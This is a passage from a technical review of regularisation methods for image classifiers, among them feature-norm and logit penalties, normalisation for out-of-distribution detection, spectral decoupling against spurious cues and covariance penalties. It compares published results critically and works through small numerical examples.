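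### Larger gains, but only on clean images

The same penalties did more for clean accuracy on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 without batch normalisation scored 73.1%, and either penalty raised this to 76.0%, slightly above the 75.7% it scored with batch normalisation. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the penalties raised accuracy from 95.5% to 96.5%, while batch normalisation gave 96.9%.

Two further experiments suggest that the feature norm itself matters. When Dauphin and Cubuk increased λ on ImageNet until the penalised networks' feature norms matched those of the batch-normalised network, accuracy came close to that of batch normalisation. Functional L2 did much worse than batch normalisation even when their logit norms were comparable. Dauphin and Cubuk also trained a ResNet-50 with Fixup and a single batch normalisation layer, placed just before the features are averaged over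 image positions. It reached 74.9% accuracy and achieved nearly 70% of the gain from using batch normalisation throughout.

A penalty can also help a network that already uses batch normalisation. EfficientNet-B8, a large image network of this kind, scored 84.3% on ImageNet without dropout. Embedding L2 raised this to 85.2% and functional L2 to 85.1%, the same as dropout at the last layer. The baseline was already regularised by strong data augmentation and by randomly skipping layers during training. The result shows that a separate penalty can improve accuracy, at least on clean images, even though embedding L2 is approximately equivalent to weight decay on the gain and shift. Neither ImageNet experiment included corrupted or re-collected images.

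Dauphin and Cubuk also tested robustness to missing features on ImageNet. They switched off half the features at test time in ResNet-50 networks trained without dropout. Accuracy fell by 22.8 points in the baseline, 18.5 with embedding L2 and 11.0 with batch normalisation. The penalised network therefore depends somewhat less than the baseline on any particular half of its features. But batch normalisation, which did best on this test, gave no benefit on CIFAR-10-C, so tolerance of missing features is a poor guide to accuracy on corrupted images.

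### Adaptive Feature Norm makes features longer

Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Larger Norm More Transferable*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied unsupervised domain adaptation, in which a network trains on labelled images from a source domain and unlabelled images from the target domain where it will be tested. They found that a network trained only on source images produced much shorter feature vectors for target images than for source images. Their method, Adaptive Feature Norm, lengthens the feature vectors in both domains.

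The first version pulls the average norm in each domain towards a fixed value R:

loss = cross-entropy on the source + λ [(mean source norm − R)² + (mean target norm − R)²]

With R = 25, for instance, source features of average length 20 and target features of average length 10 would both have to grow, and the target features would have to grow more. A very large R makes the penalty's gradient explode, so Xu and colleagues also designed a stepwise version. It penalises each example, from either domain, by

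λ (‖h_old‖ + Δr − ‖h‖)²

where h_old is the feature vector under the weights from the previous step. The target length is always Δr beyond the last one. At the start of each step, the derivative of the squared term with respect to ‖h‖ is −2Δr, a constant outward push however long the vector already is. Embedding L2 does the reverse, with an inward pull that grows with length.

The gains were large. Office-Home contains 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles, giving twelve source-target pairs. A ResNet-50 trained only on the source averaged 46.1% accuracy across these pairs, compared with 65.4% for the fixed-R version and 67.3% for the stepwise version. On VisDA2017, where the source images are computer renderings and the targets are photographs, a ResNet-101's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 76.1%.

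The comparison with source-only training greatly overstates the effect of longer features, because the measured gain also includes the benefit of seeing target images. Four other adaptation methods that used the same target images scored between 56.3% and 63.8% on Office-Home. Adaptive Feature Norm scored 3.5 points higher than the best of these, even though that competitor averaged its predictions over ten crops of each image. On Office-31, a smaller dataset of office objects, the stepwise version of Adaptive Feature Norm scored 85.7%, slightly below the same competitor's 86.6%.

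It is also unclear whether greater length itself helps. Xu and colleagues argue that short feature vectors are fragile because a small displacement can change their angle and so their predicted class. A sideways displacement of 1 turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees but a vector of length 10 by only about 6 degrees. But if the network multiplied all its features by ten, the displacement would also grow tenfold and the angle would not change. The length of target features can matter only relative to the disturbances that affect them or to the length of the source features, and a common rescaling changes neither ratio.

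Their results partly support this reading. Pulling both domains to R = 1 already worked, and at that value the method still matches the two domains' average norms and trains the network on target images. Larger values of R worked better, up to a point. Accuracy on VisDA2017 also rose as they used more of the unlabelled target images, from a quarter of them to all. They did not report the control that would isolate the effect of length, which is to enlarge only the source features and test on a target domain the network has never seen.

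The unlabelled images may also help by making the network's predictions on target images more confident, which other adaptation methods train for directly. The network can increase the feature norm of a target image by activating detectors it learned from labelled source images, and this tends to raise its confidence. Adding a term that minimises the entropy of the predictions gained another 0.8 points on one benchmark and 1.4 on Office-31, so the norm term did not supply all the benefit of confident predictions, though it may have supplied some.

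The results of Xu and colleagues and of Dauphin and Cubuk are therefore compatible. If training features have length 20 and shifted features length 10, embedding L2 could halve both and leave their ratio at one half. Adaptive Feature Norm moves the ratio towards 1, which it can do only because it has images from the shifted domain. Dauphin and Cubuk did not report feature norms on corrupted images, so we can't tell whether their penalty changed the ratio. The results for Adaptive Feature Norm are good evidence that a difference in norm between domains can be worth correcting, but weak evidence against using a norm penalty when the shift is not known in advance.

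### Unseen domains and unseen forgeries

Later experiments come closer to testing an unknown shift. In *Unlocking the Hidden Potential of CLIP in Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, Yermakov, Cech and Matas (2025) trained a classifier to distinguish real face videos from manipulated ones. They started from the image encoder of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pairs of images and text, and updated only a new head and the gains and biases of layer normalisation. They trained on one collection of videos and tested on five others, with and without scaling the feature vectors to length 1.

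AUROC here measures performance on the classification task itself, as the probability that a random fake video scores higher than a random real one. Hard normalisation improved it on all five test collections, by an average of 2.0 points. The smallest gain was from 92.24% to 92.72% and the largest from 83.57% to 88.81%. Normalisation also slowed the decline in validation performance during long training runs, which suggests less overfitting.

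This is the most consistent gain from hard normalisation under a real shift, but it is weak evidence of what normalisation adds beyond weight decay, because Yermakov and colleagues trained without weight decay. They mostly updated layer normalisation gains and shifts, and decay on these could have limited the features too. They also built a new validation set because the original resembled the training data too closely to reveal overfitting. The new set combined 15% of the test set with images from other deepfake datasets and their own forgeries. They therefore used some shifted data to choose methods and stopping points, which the DomainBed rules would not allow.

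Gupta and Sethi (2026), in *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization*, ran a stricter test on unseen domains, with 384 training runs on four DomainBed datasets. Their combined method rescales the features by learned factors during training, pulls the average features of the source domains together, and penalises the variance of the feature norm within each batch. Its accuracy averaged 1.61 points below ERM's and was lower on all four datasets, by 0.77 to 2.96 points. With so few datasets, their main statistical test gave p = 0.125, and they do not claim a real difference.

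The norm penalty probably does not cause the deficit. Gupta and Sethi ran a control that used the package's training code with fixed rescaling and every penalty switched off. It averaged 68.4%, almost the same as the full package at 68.5%, while ERM reached 70.1%. The package's code differs from ERM in several ways. For example, it clips gradients and passes each domain through the network separately, which changes the statistics that batch normalisation stores.

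A closer test of the penalties compares this control with a version that keeps the rescaling fixed but turns on the norm-variance and domain-alignment penalties. The package's remaining penalties are zero in that version because all its scaling factors are equal. Together, the two penalties changed accuracy by +1.9 points on PACS, +0.5 on VLCS (four combined photograph collections), −2.2 on OfficeHome and +0.1 on TerraIncognita (wildlife photographs from cameras at different locations), an average gain of 0.05 points. Gupta and Sethi treat comparisons with these two versions as descriptive only.

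Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the feature norm. The variance penalty mainly discourages differences in feature length between images, although shrinking all the features also reduces the variance. The penalty's coefficient was 0.05, against 0.5 for the alignment penalty, so alignment could account for most of the changes in either direction. These runs also used no weight decay. They do not support the idea that more uniform feature norms help on unseen domains, but a direct test of embedding L2 on DomainBed could still give a different result.

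### Better detection of unfamiliar inputs

Hard normalisation has had its clearest success in detecting inputs from classes the network has never seen. With a two-line code change, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2024), in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, scaled the features to length 1 during training and used their length before scaling as the detection score. An input with short features is treated as unfamiliar.

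With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs, normalisation raised AUROC against SVHN from 77.8% to 96.0%. With a small vision transformer, it raised AUROC from 62.2% to 92.0%. Clean accuracy fell slightly in the ResNet, from 93.7% to 93.4%, and did not change in the transformer.

Haas and colleagues explain the result through the sideways gradient. Ordinary cross-entropy training tends to give all feature vectors similar lengths, a property of neural collapse, so length carries little information about the input. With hard normalisation, the loss no longer depends on raw length, so each update is sideways and makes the raw vector a little longer. Features that many training images share receive the most consistent updates, so familiar images should end up with the longest vectors. Consistent with this, they found that the training images with the longest final vectors were those whose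 features had changed most during training. They did not establish why larger changes also go with higher confidence and accuracy.

The benefit depended on the training data. On TinyImageNet, normalisation raised a ResNet-18's AUROC for detecting SVHN images from 65.7% to 85.4% but lowered it slightly for CIFAR-100, from 63.5% to 62.0%. Although SVHN detection improved, the ResNet-18's clean accuracy fell from 46.5% to 39.9%, and a ResNet-50's fell by 3.4 points. Haas and colleagues trained these networks for only 60 epochs, so the networks may not have converged. They did not measure accuracy on shifted images of the known classes.

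LogitNorm (Wei et al., 2022) normalises the logits instead of the features. During training, it replaces the logits z in the softmax with z/(τ‖z‖), where τ is a tuned constant. This fixes the length of the logit vector at 1/τ, so a network can't reduce its loss by scaling up the features or the head's weights.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, found that LogitNorm concentrated the features in a few directions and encouraged unfamiliar inputs to cluster near the origin. They attribute both side effects to normalising by a quantity roughly proportional to the feature norm. The loss ignores the length of the logits, so it does not itself reward short features. The account of Haas and colleagues, in which the features of familiar inputs grow and those of unfamiliar inputs lag behind, could explain the clustering equally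 well.

Their extension, ELogitNorm, divides the logits by the average distance from h to the boundaries between the predicted class and each other class:

D = mean over k of (z_top − z_k) / ‖w_top − w_k‖

where z_top is the largest logit and w_k is the row of W for class k. Ignoring biases, doubling h doubles both z and D, so the loss still does not depend on the length of the features. Doubling W doubles z but not D, so unlike LogitNorm it leaves the scale of the head free. It also has no constant to tune.

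Ding and colleagues compared the three losses on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, using a ResNet-18 and the same weight decay throughout. In a reply to reviewers, they also reported accuracy on shifted images of the known classes, which most detection papers omit. The shifted images were newly collected photographs, corrupted photographs, and renditions such as drawings and sculptures. In the table, "near" unfamiliar inputs resemble the training classes more closely than "far" ones, and the detection score is the largest softmax probability.

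| Training loss | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under shift (%) | AUROC, near (%) | AUROC, far (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 86.37 | 43.92 | 83.34 | 90.13 |
| LogitNorm | 86.04 | 44.20 | 82.66 | 93.04 |
| ELogitNorm | 86.39 | 44.86 | 83.06 | 93.58 |

LogitNorm gained 0.28 points of accuracy under shift and lost 0.33 on clean images. ELogitNorm gained 0.94 points under shift with almost no change on clean images, so better clean accuracy doesn't explain its gain. But Ding and colleagues don't report how much the results on shifted images vary between runs, and their average covers three very different sources, so it could hide a loss on one of them. ELogitNorm also improved detection much more than accuracy under shift, removing 35% of the ranking errors on far unfamiliar inputs but less than 2% of the classification errors under shift.

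Ding and colleagues also repeated the detection test with the shifted images counted as familiar, since they belong to known classes. AUROC for near unfamiliar inputs fell from 83.34% to 54.35% with cross-entropy, and it fell to 51.92% with LogitNorm and 52.29% with ELogitNorm. All three networks were barely better than chance at distinguishing a drawing of a known class from a photograph of a new one. For far inputs, the two normalised losses kept their advantage, at 72.42% and 73.62% against 66.11% for cross-entropy. Low confidence on anything unusual helps a network flag new classes, but it also makes the network reject shifted images it should classify.

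Even the detection gains depend on the scoring method. With SCALE, which rescales a trained network's features before scoring, ELogitNorm lowered near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-200 from 84.84% to 80.84%. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) show in *One Model, Many Behaviors* that such reversals are common. They tested 21 detection methods on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different training recipes. The pairing of recipe and detection method explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone.

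Krumpl and colleagues also found that average detection improved with clean accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe, and then declined slightly. Some of the more accurate recipes, such as those that blend training images, compressed the features and narrowed the range of the largest logits, which increased the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Smaller or more uniform outputs therefore do not reliably improve detection either. The study did not isolate the effect of a feature-norm penalty in any of its 56 recipes, and it did not measure accuracy on shifted images of known classes.

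## Can these penalties stop a network relying on spurious cues?

A penalty on the logits can make a network rely less on a spurious cue, and in a simplified model it does so more directly than weight decay. The experiments are less convincing because all the gains on spurious cues came with coefficients tuned on test data or for the worst-performing group, and no study reports a baseline with equally well-tuned weight decay. The experiments also penalised the logits rather than the feature norm, so they are only indirect evidence about embedding L2.

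### How an easy cue starves other features

The cross-entropy gradient from an example is proportional to the probability that the network gives to the wrong class. In a two-class problem, that probability for an example with margin m is

α = 1 / (1 + e^m)

This is 0.5 when the network is undecided, 0.05 at a margin of 2.94 and 0.0025 at a margin of 6.

Suppose a network is trained on 1,000 photographs of birds, the background matches the bird in 950 of them, and the network learns the background first. The bird's shape is a reliable cue in every photograph, and the total gradient for learning it is the sum of α over all of them, which starts at 500. A network that uses only the background reaches its lowest loss at a margin of 2.94 on the matching photographs and −2.94 on the 50 exceptions. By then the total has fallen to 95, and half of that comes from the exceptions, which a large network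 can also fit by memorising them. If the background matched in every photograph, the margin would keep growing, and at a margin of 6 the total would be only 2.5.

This effect is called gradient starvation. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) demonstrated it in *Gradient Starvation* with two classes of points that form curved, interlocking shapes in a plane. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could barely separate the classes, a small network learned to use only the horizontal coordinate. Weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser did not restore the curved boundary, but a penalty on the logits did.

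Pezeshki and colleagues point out that ignoring the weaker features can protect the network from overfitting if the easy cue still works at test time. Countering gradient starvation therefore helps only if the neglected features are more reliable under shift than the easy cue.

### What the logit penalty changes

For their theory, Pezeshki and colleagues approximate a very wide network by a model that is linear in its parameters θ. They split its training logits into independent directions, which they call features. Each has a strength s_j, which measures how far the logits move when the parameters change by a fixed amount. If feature j contributes a response z_j to the logits, the parameters that produce it must have length z_j/s_j. The two penalties are therefore

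weight decay: (λ/2) Σ z_j² / s_j²

logit penalty: (λ/2) Σ z_j²

Spectral decoupling replaces weight decay with a penalty on the logits, which removes the advantage that weight decay gives to strong features. For a response of a given size, weight decay penalizes a feature of strength 10 a hundred times less than a feature of strength 1, while the logit penalty is the same for both.

The replacement also changes how the examples interact. With weight decay, the margin of example i at the optimum is

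m_i = (1/λ) Σ_k M_ik α_k

where M_ik measures how similar examples i and k are to the network, with strong features counting most. Every margin then depends on how well the network fits all the other examples. With the logit penalty, the sum disappears and the optimum is m_i = α_i/λ, so the network can fit each example separately. At λ = 0.1, every training example ends up with a margin of 1.63, however strong the features are.

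Pezeshki and colleagues proved that, for two weakly coupled features under weight decay, strengthening the stronger one reduces the response that the network learns to the weaker one. The bird photographs show why this matters. Suppose the background adds a to the margin of the matching photographs and subtracts a from that of the exceptions, while the shape adds b to both. The shape has strength 1. The following values minimise the average loss plus the penalty:

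| Penalty | Strength of background | Background, a | Shape, b | Margin on exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, λ = 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Weight decay, λ = 0.1 | 10 | 2.2 | 0.8 | −1.4 |
| Weight decay, λ = 0.001 | 10 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Logit penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1 or 10 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Strengthening the background reduces the response to shape from 1.2 to 0.8, and the network then misclassifies every exception. With the logit penalty, the network doesn't use the background at all, because shape alone gives every photograph its ideal margin. Any use of the background would push the matching photographs above that margin and the exceptions below it.

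With much weaker weight decay, the network also classifies the exceptions correctly, although it still uses the background. Tuning weight decay would therefore achieve most of what the logit penalty does in this example. Training may take a long time, because a gradient step changes the response to a feature in proportion to the square of the feature's strength. For the same gradient, the network learns the shape a hundred times more slowly than the background. The logit penalty does not remove this difference in speed, and the theory guarantees only where training ends.

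The example also leaves out memorisation. A large network can give the exceptions a margin of 1.6 by memorising them, and the logit penalty does not favour the bird's shape over memorised details. Only experiments can show which solution a real network learns.

The spectral decoupling penalty is the same, apart from its scale, as the functional L2 penalty that outperformed tuned weight decay in Dauphin and Cubuk's test on corrupted images. For a network with K logits, a coefficient of λ in spectral decoupling corresponds to λK/2 in functional L2.

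### The original experiments

Pezeshki and colleagues tested the penalty on Colored MNIST, in which the network must distinguish handwritten digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. Each digit is red or green. The colour matches the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the batch, but in only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that uses only shape can't be expected to exceed 75% accuracy.

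Ordinary training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. With the logit penalty, the figures were 70.0% and 68.4%. A network trained on greyscale digits, which had no colour to rely on, scored 73.0% on the test images. Invariant risk minimisation, which compares training sets with different colour correlations, scored 67.1%. The logit penalty did about as well without needing to know which set each image came from.

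The penalised network had still learned the colour. On coloured images with no digit, both it and the ordinary network scored 9.4%, because both followed the misleading colour. But the ordinary network was completely confident in these predictions and the penalised network was not, so in the penalised network a digit's shape could outweigh the colour. The penalty removes the spurious cue in the bird example but did not here, where the colour was a better guide to the training labels than the shape was.

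This result shows little about what the penalty adds to weight decay, because the ordinary network was trained without it. Pezeshki and colleagues also tuned the settings on the test environment, which is standard for this task, and they describe the result only as a probe of what the penalty can do. They got the best result by applying the penalty from step 450 onwards with a coefficient of 0.00002. Overfitting on ordinary test data also began at step 450, so they suggest experimenters might be able to choose the starting step without looking at shifted data.

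Their second test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with a ResNet-50 that classified hair as blond or dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,000 training images show blond men. Ordinary training reached 94.6% accuracy on average, but only 40.4% on the worst group. With a logit penalty, average accuracy fell to 91.6% and worst-group accuracy rose to 83.2%. Group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that trains on the group with the highest loss, reached 87.8% on the worst group, but it requires a group label for each training image.

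However, this was not the simple penalty. It pulled the logits towards a target γ instead of zero:

(λ/2) ‖z − γ‖²

Here z is the network's output for one image. Pezeshki and colleagues chose λ and γ separately for each hair colour, four coefficients in all, to give the best worst-group accuracy. Separate targets can also move the decision boundary towards the rarer class. Blond hair is the rarer class and blond men were the worst group, so part of the gain may come from correcting the class imbalance rather than from learning better features.

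They also reported that the simple penalty raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under adversarial attack from 30.1% to 67.7%, with almost no change on clean images. They chose the penalty's coefficient based on the average of clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. The gain suggests larger margins around the training images, but it is little evidence of how the network would perform when a cue stops predicting the label.

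### New hospitals and a planted cue

In *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2021) compared the logit penalty with weight decay. They trained EfficientNet-b0, a small image network, to recognise prostate cancer in microscope images from a hospital in Helsinki, and tested it on four sets of images that differed increasingly from the training data. Each result is an average over five networks.

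The simple logit penalty scored higher than weight decay on all four sets of images. The gain was 0.35 percentage points on the images most similar to the training images, then 1.0, 3.6, and finally 9.5 points on images from a different medical centre. Because the gain on familiar images was so small, this pattern suggests that the penalty improved robustness and not just overall accuracy.

Much of the largest gain seems to involve colour. Laboratories stain tissue with dyes at different intensities. When Pohjonen and colleagues adjusted the colours of the external images to match the training images, the accuracy of the weight-decay networks rose by 7.5 points. These networks still did slightly worse than the logit-penalty networks did on unadjusted images. The penalty alone may therefore have achieved most of what a specialised colour correction does.

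Tests with artificial changes gave a similar but less uniform result. All the networks compared had been trained with random image transformations, including sharpening but not blurring. The logit penalty added 4.6 points under the strongest sharpening and 12.4 points under heavy blur. It also added 1.2 to 8.5 points when one of the two dyes was weakened, but made no difference when the other was weakened.

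The comparison favours the logit penalty, because Pohjonen and colleagues tried six values of its coefficient on validation images but fixed weight decay at 0.0001. They switched weight decay off in the networks with the logit penalty, so they did not test whether the two work better together. They chose a coefficient of 0.01, which in their code equals a functional L2 strength of 0.005. This is 1/200 of the value Dauphin and Cubuk used on CIFAR-10, so a strength that works well for one network is a poor guide to choosing one for another.

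The logit penalty helped much less when the training images contained a planted spurious cue. Small square patches appeared on 25% of the healthy training images and 2.5% of the cancerous ones. The test images reversed this pattern, with patches on every cancerous image and no healthy ones. Networks with weight decay scored 75.2%, and networks trained with patches on every image scored 87.5%. The simple logit penalty gave no improvement over weight decay. The four-coefficient version reached 83.7%, but only after extensive tuning on the test images, and small changes to the coefficients removed much of the gain.

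A more realistic test used chest X-rays to detect COVID-19. Pohjonen and colleagues first trained on positive and negative images from the same group of hospitals. They then added over 100,000 negative images from a single hospital, which let a network do well in training just by recognising where an image came from. The added images lowered AUROC on an external test set by about the same amount for both methods (0.065 and 0.067). The four-coefficient logit penalty, this time tuned on validation data, therefore did not prevent the shortcut.

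They report that the logit penalty still had the higher AUROC with either training set, by about 0.035. They attribute this advantage to better tolerance of differences between images, not to less reliance on the shortcut. One passage of the paper assigns the higher scores to weight decay, apparently by mistake.

### Weight decay changes the head more than the features

A network can misclassify a waterbird photographed on land for two reasons. Its features may not encode the bird's shape, as strong gradient starvation would imply, or they may encode it but the final linear layer gives it too little weight. To separate these explanations, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, froze the features and retrained the final layer from scratch on held-out images in which all groups were equally common. If the retrained layer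 does well on the worst group, the features already contained the information it needed.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. Retraining the head changed these figures to 91.1% and 90.0%. The ordinary network's features were therefore just as useful, and group DRO had mainly learned a better head. Reweighting the classes or groups during training also improved worst-group accuracy when combined with early stopping, but retraining the head removed most of the difference from ordinary training. This adds to the doubt about Pezeshki and colleagues' CelebA result, since correcting the class imbalance can raise worst-group accuracy without improving the features.

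These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which limits what the test can show about starvation. A ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet reached 88.2% on Waterbirds with a new head. It had learned its bird-shape features from ImageNet, so the backgrounds in Waterbirds could not have starved them. Networks trained from random weights were not competitive on Waterbirds, but they came much closer to the pretrained ones on CelebA.

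Izmailov and colleagues then varied weight decay on four image datasets. On CelebA, the network trained without decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy with its original head, about 5 points below the best setting, but the highest after they retrained the heads. On Waterbirds, zero decay also did worse with the original head but was close to the best after retraining. Decay appeared to improve the features only on a set of satellite images. On the two benchmarks with a clear spurious cue, decay therefore helped by making the head rely less on that cue.

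Retraining the head requires images with group labels, so it can diagnose a network but is not a fair comparison for a penalty that needs no such labels. It would be a useful test of the logit penalty, which might also work by changing only the head. Izmailov and colleagues did not evaluate methods for reducing gradient starvation, but suggest doing so in future work.

Weight decay matters more when training explicitly targets the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO needed stronger decay than usual to do well on Waterbirds and CelebA. A large network can fit every training image, which brings every group's loss near zero and leaves group DRO with little difference between groups to correct. Strong decay keeps the losses above zero, so those differences remain. This benefit depends on knowing the groups, and it does not imply that equally strong decay would help ordinary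 training.

### How much the decay coefficient matters

In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Truong and Truong (2026) trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 images with coloured borders. Each class had its own colour, which appeared on 95% of its training images. They then measured accuracy on images without borders. They expected moderate weight decay to work best. Their theory was that networks first learn a shortcut that needs large weights, and decay then slowly pushes them towards a solution with smaller weights that uses the object.

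The table shows accuracy in percent, with the AdamW decay coefficients in brackets. In the CelebA task, the network had to recognise smiling, and blond hair was the spurious cue.

| Network and test | Weak decay | Moderate decay | Strong decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network without normalisation, clean CIFAR-10 | 58–69 (0.001–0.01) | 55–58 (0.05–0.3) | 26–44 (0.5–1) |
| ResNet-18 without normalisation, clean CIFAR-10 | 60.0 (0.01) | 69.8 (0.1) | 49.5 (1) |
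| ResNet-18 with batch normalisation, clean CIFAR-10 | 73.9 (0.01) | 78.1 (0.1) | 74.7 (1) |
| Small network, worst group on CelebA | 89.1 (0.001) | 88.0 (0.1) | 87.0 (1) |

Moderate decay was best for ResNet-18, but those figures come from single training runs. In the small network, weak decay did best, which contradicts both the theory and the paper's figure caption. Strong decay can lower clean accuracy by preventing the network from learning much, so the low scores do not necessarily mean that it relied more on the borders.

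On Waterbirds, the small network had to learn bird shapes from few images, and its worst-group accuracy stayed between 7% and 9% as Truong and Truong raised decay from 0.0001 to 1. In the coloured-border experiment, the strength of the cue mattered more than most changes in decay. With decay fixed at 0.1, the small network's clean accuracy was 78.2% when the border colour matched the class half the time, 58.5% when it matched 95% of the time, and 10.2%, about chance, when it always matched. In the last case, nothing in the training images favours using the object over the border.

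Weight decay can also explain gains that researchers attribute to another method. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) studied training methods that use masks to mark irrelevant parts of an image and penalise the network for responding to them. One test, DecoyMNIST, adds a grey patch to each handwritten digit, and its shade reveals the label in training.

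For four of these methods, accuracy on DecoyMNIST did not depend on how many training images had masks, but it fell quickly when Ghitu and colleagues moved weight decay away from its tuned value. Much of the improvement credited to the masks therefore seems to have come from weight decay. On a harder set of skin images, they concluded that weight decay and the strength of the mask penalty were among the most critical settings. However, one of their own methods worked on DecoyMNIST without any weight decay, and changing the decay barely affected it. The plain baseline in their main comparison had no regularisation, so its worst-group accuracy of 22.4% on DecoyMNIST does not show what tuned weight decay could achieve alone.

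### Does the logit penalty add anything to tuned decay?

No one has yet shown that these penalties improve robustness to spurious cues beyond weight decay. In the planted-patch test, the simple penalty did not beat even a fixed, untuned amount of weight decay. The four-coefficient version did better there and on CelebA, but tuning it to do so requires examples that break the spurious correlation. Someone with such examples could also use them to tune weight decay or retrain the head, and retraining the head raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22 points.

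The case for these penalties is stronger when image quality changes, as with a new scanner or a different stain. The simple penalty helped there with a coefficient chosen on ordinary validation images, and its gain of 9.5 points at a new hospital is large. Tuning weight decay might have produced some of that gain, but Dauphin and Cubuk's results on corrupted images suggest that it would not always produce all of it.

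## How do covariance penalties work, and what have they achieved?

Covariance penalties discourage a network from computing the same thing in several feature coordinates. Their largest gains come when experimenters train a new head on frozen features to recognize new classes. There is much less evidence on whether they help when the inputs change and the network keeps its original head. The cleanest test of this dates from 2015 and uses pairs of handwritten digits.

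### Decorrelation also shrinks the features

As defined earlier, the DeCov penalty is

L_DeCov = ½ Σ C_ij², summed over i ≠ j

If two features each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, their covariance is also 0.8. It appears twice in C, so the penalty is ½ (0.64 + 0.64) = 0.64. Halving both features lowers the covariance to 0.2 and the penalty to 0.04, but the correlation is still 0.8. A network can therefore remove 94% of the penalty without making its features any less redundant.

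The gradient shows how much of this shrinking to expect. For coordinate a of one example in a batch of N, it is

∂L_DeCov/∂h_a = (2/N) Σ C_aj (h_j − μ_j), summed over j ≠ a

Cogswell and colleagues print the gradient without the factor of 2, which only changes the scale of λ. Coordinate j affects h_a in proportion to its covariance with a and its distance from its own mean on that example. A specialised feature, such as a detector for cats' ears, is close to its mean on most images without cats, so it has little effect on the other features on those images.

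In the two-feature example, gradient descent on the DeCov penalty lowers both features on an image where both are above their means. On an image where one is above and the other below, it moves them further apart. The variation that the features share therefore shrinks, while the difference between them grows. If the features were free variables and only the penalty acted on them, very small steps would leave the determinant of C at its starting value of 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The covariance would fall to zero and each variance would fall from 1 to √0.36 = 0.6, so DeCov would also remove 40% of the features' total variance.

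A covariance penalty therefore partly acts as an indirect limit on feature size, though it limits only variation around the mean, whereas embedding L2 also limits the mean. Still, a gain from DeCov could come from smaller features instead of less redundant ones. Cogswell and colleagues compared DeCov with an L2 penalty on the weights but not with a feature-norm penalty, a comparison that would have helped separate the two explanations.

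### A floor under the variance

The shrinking is a more serious problem in self-supervised learning, where a network trains without labels. In *VICReg*, Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021) trained networks to produce similar vectors for two altered copies of the same image. A network could do this perfectly by giving every image the same vector, and a covariance penalty would not prevent it. They therefore added a variance term, which is zero only if every coordinate has a standard deviation of at least 1 over the batch. They based the term on the standard deviation because the gradient of the variance vanishes as the values converge, so a term based on the variance would not push them apart.

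VCReg drops the part of VICReg that compares two copies of an image and adds the other two terms to ordinary supervised training:

α (1/H) Σ max(0, 1 − √C_ii) + β (1/(H(H − 1))) Σ C_ij²

The first sum runs over all H coordinates and the second over all pairs with i ≠ j. In the two-feature example, halving the features lowers the covariance term by 0.60β but raises the variance term by 0.5α. With α = 0.64 and β = 0.04, two of the values that Zhu and colleagues tried, the covariance term falls by 0.024 and the variance term rises by 0.32, so shrinking the features no longer reduces the total penalty.

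Barlow Twins, an earlier self-supervised method, avoids the problem by standardising each coordinate over the batch, so it effectively penalises correlations instead of covariances. The table compares the three approaches on the two-feature example.

| The two features | Correlation | DeCov | VCReg's variance term, before α | Squared correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 1 each | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
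| Both halved | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| After DeCov alone, variance 0.6 each | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |

Shrinking the features does not reduce a correlation penalty, but a coordinate can satisfy the penalty while hardly varying. VCReg also sets a minimum variance for each coordinate. Neural collapse on the 1,000 ImageNet classes would leave a ResNet-50's features varying in only 999 directions, but meeting VCReg's targets of minimum variance and zero covariance requires variation in all 2,048. The features must therefore also differ between images of the same class. This extra variation could reflect a bird's posture, the background or noise, since neither term depends on whether the variation is useful.

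### Small batches make the estimate noisy

During training, the covariance matrix is estimated from the current batch. The deviations of N examples from their mean span at most N − 1 directions, so with 256 examples and 2,048 features, at least 1,793 directions have no variance in the batch, whatever features the network learns. The estimated matrix is therefore singular, as Nguyen-Lam, Pham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unlocking Compositional Generalization in Continual Few-Shot Learning*. This means the features cannot all vary within that batch and also be uncorrelated.

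The noise also adds to the penalty. If two features are truly independent, with variances σ_i² and σ_j², their covariance in a batch is still not exactly zero, and its square averages

σ_i² σ_j² / (N − 1)

For two features with variance 1 and a batch of 256, sampling noise contributes 0.0039 to the average penalty. A true correlation of 0.05 contributes only 0.0025, so most of the average penalty on such a pair would come from noise. A network can reduce the noise part by shrinking the features' variances, but not by decorrelating them. Without a floor on the variances, a small batch therefore makes a covariance penalty act even more like a limit on feature size.

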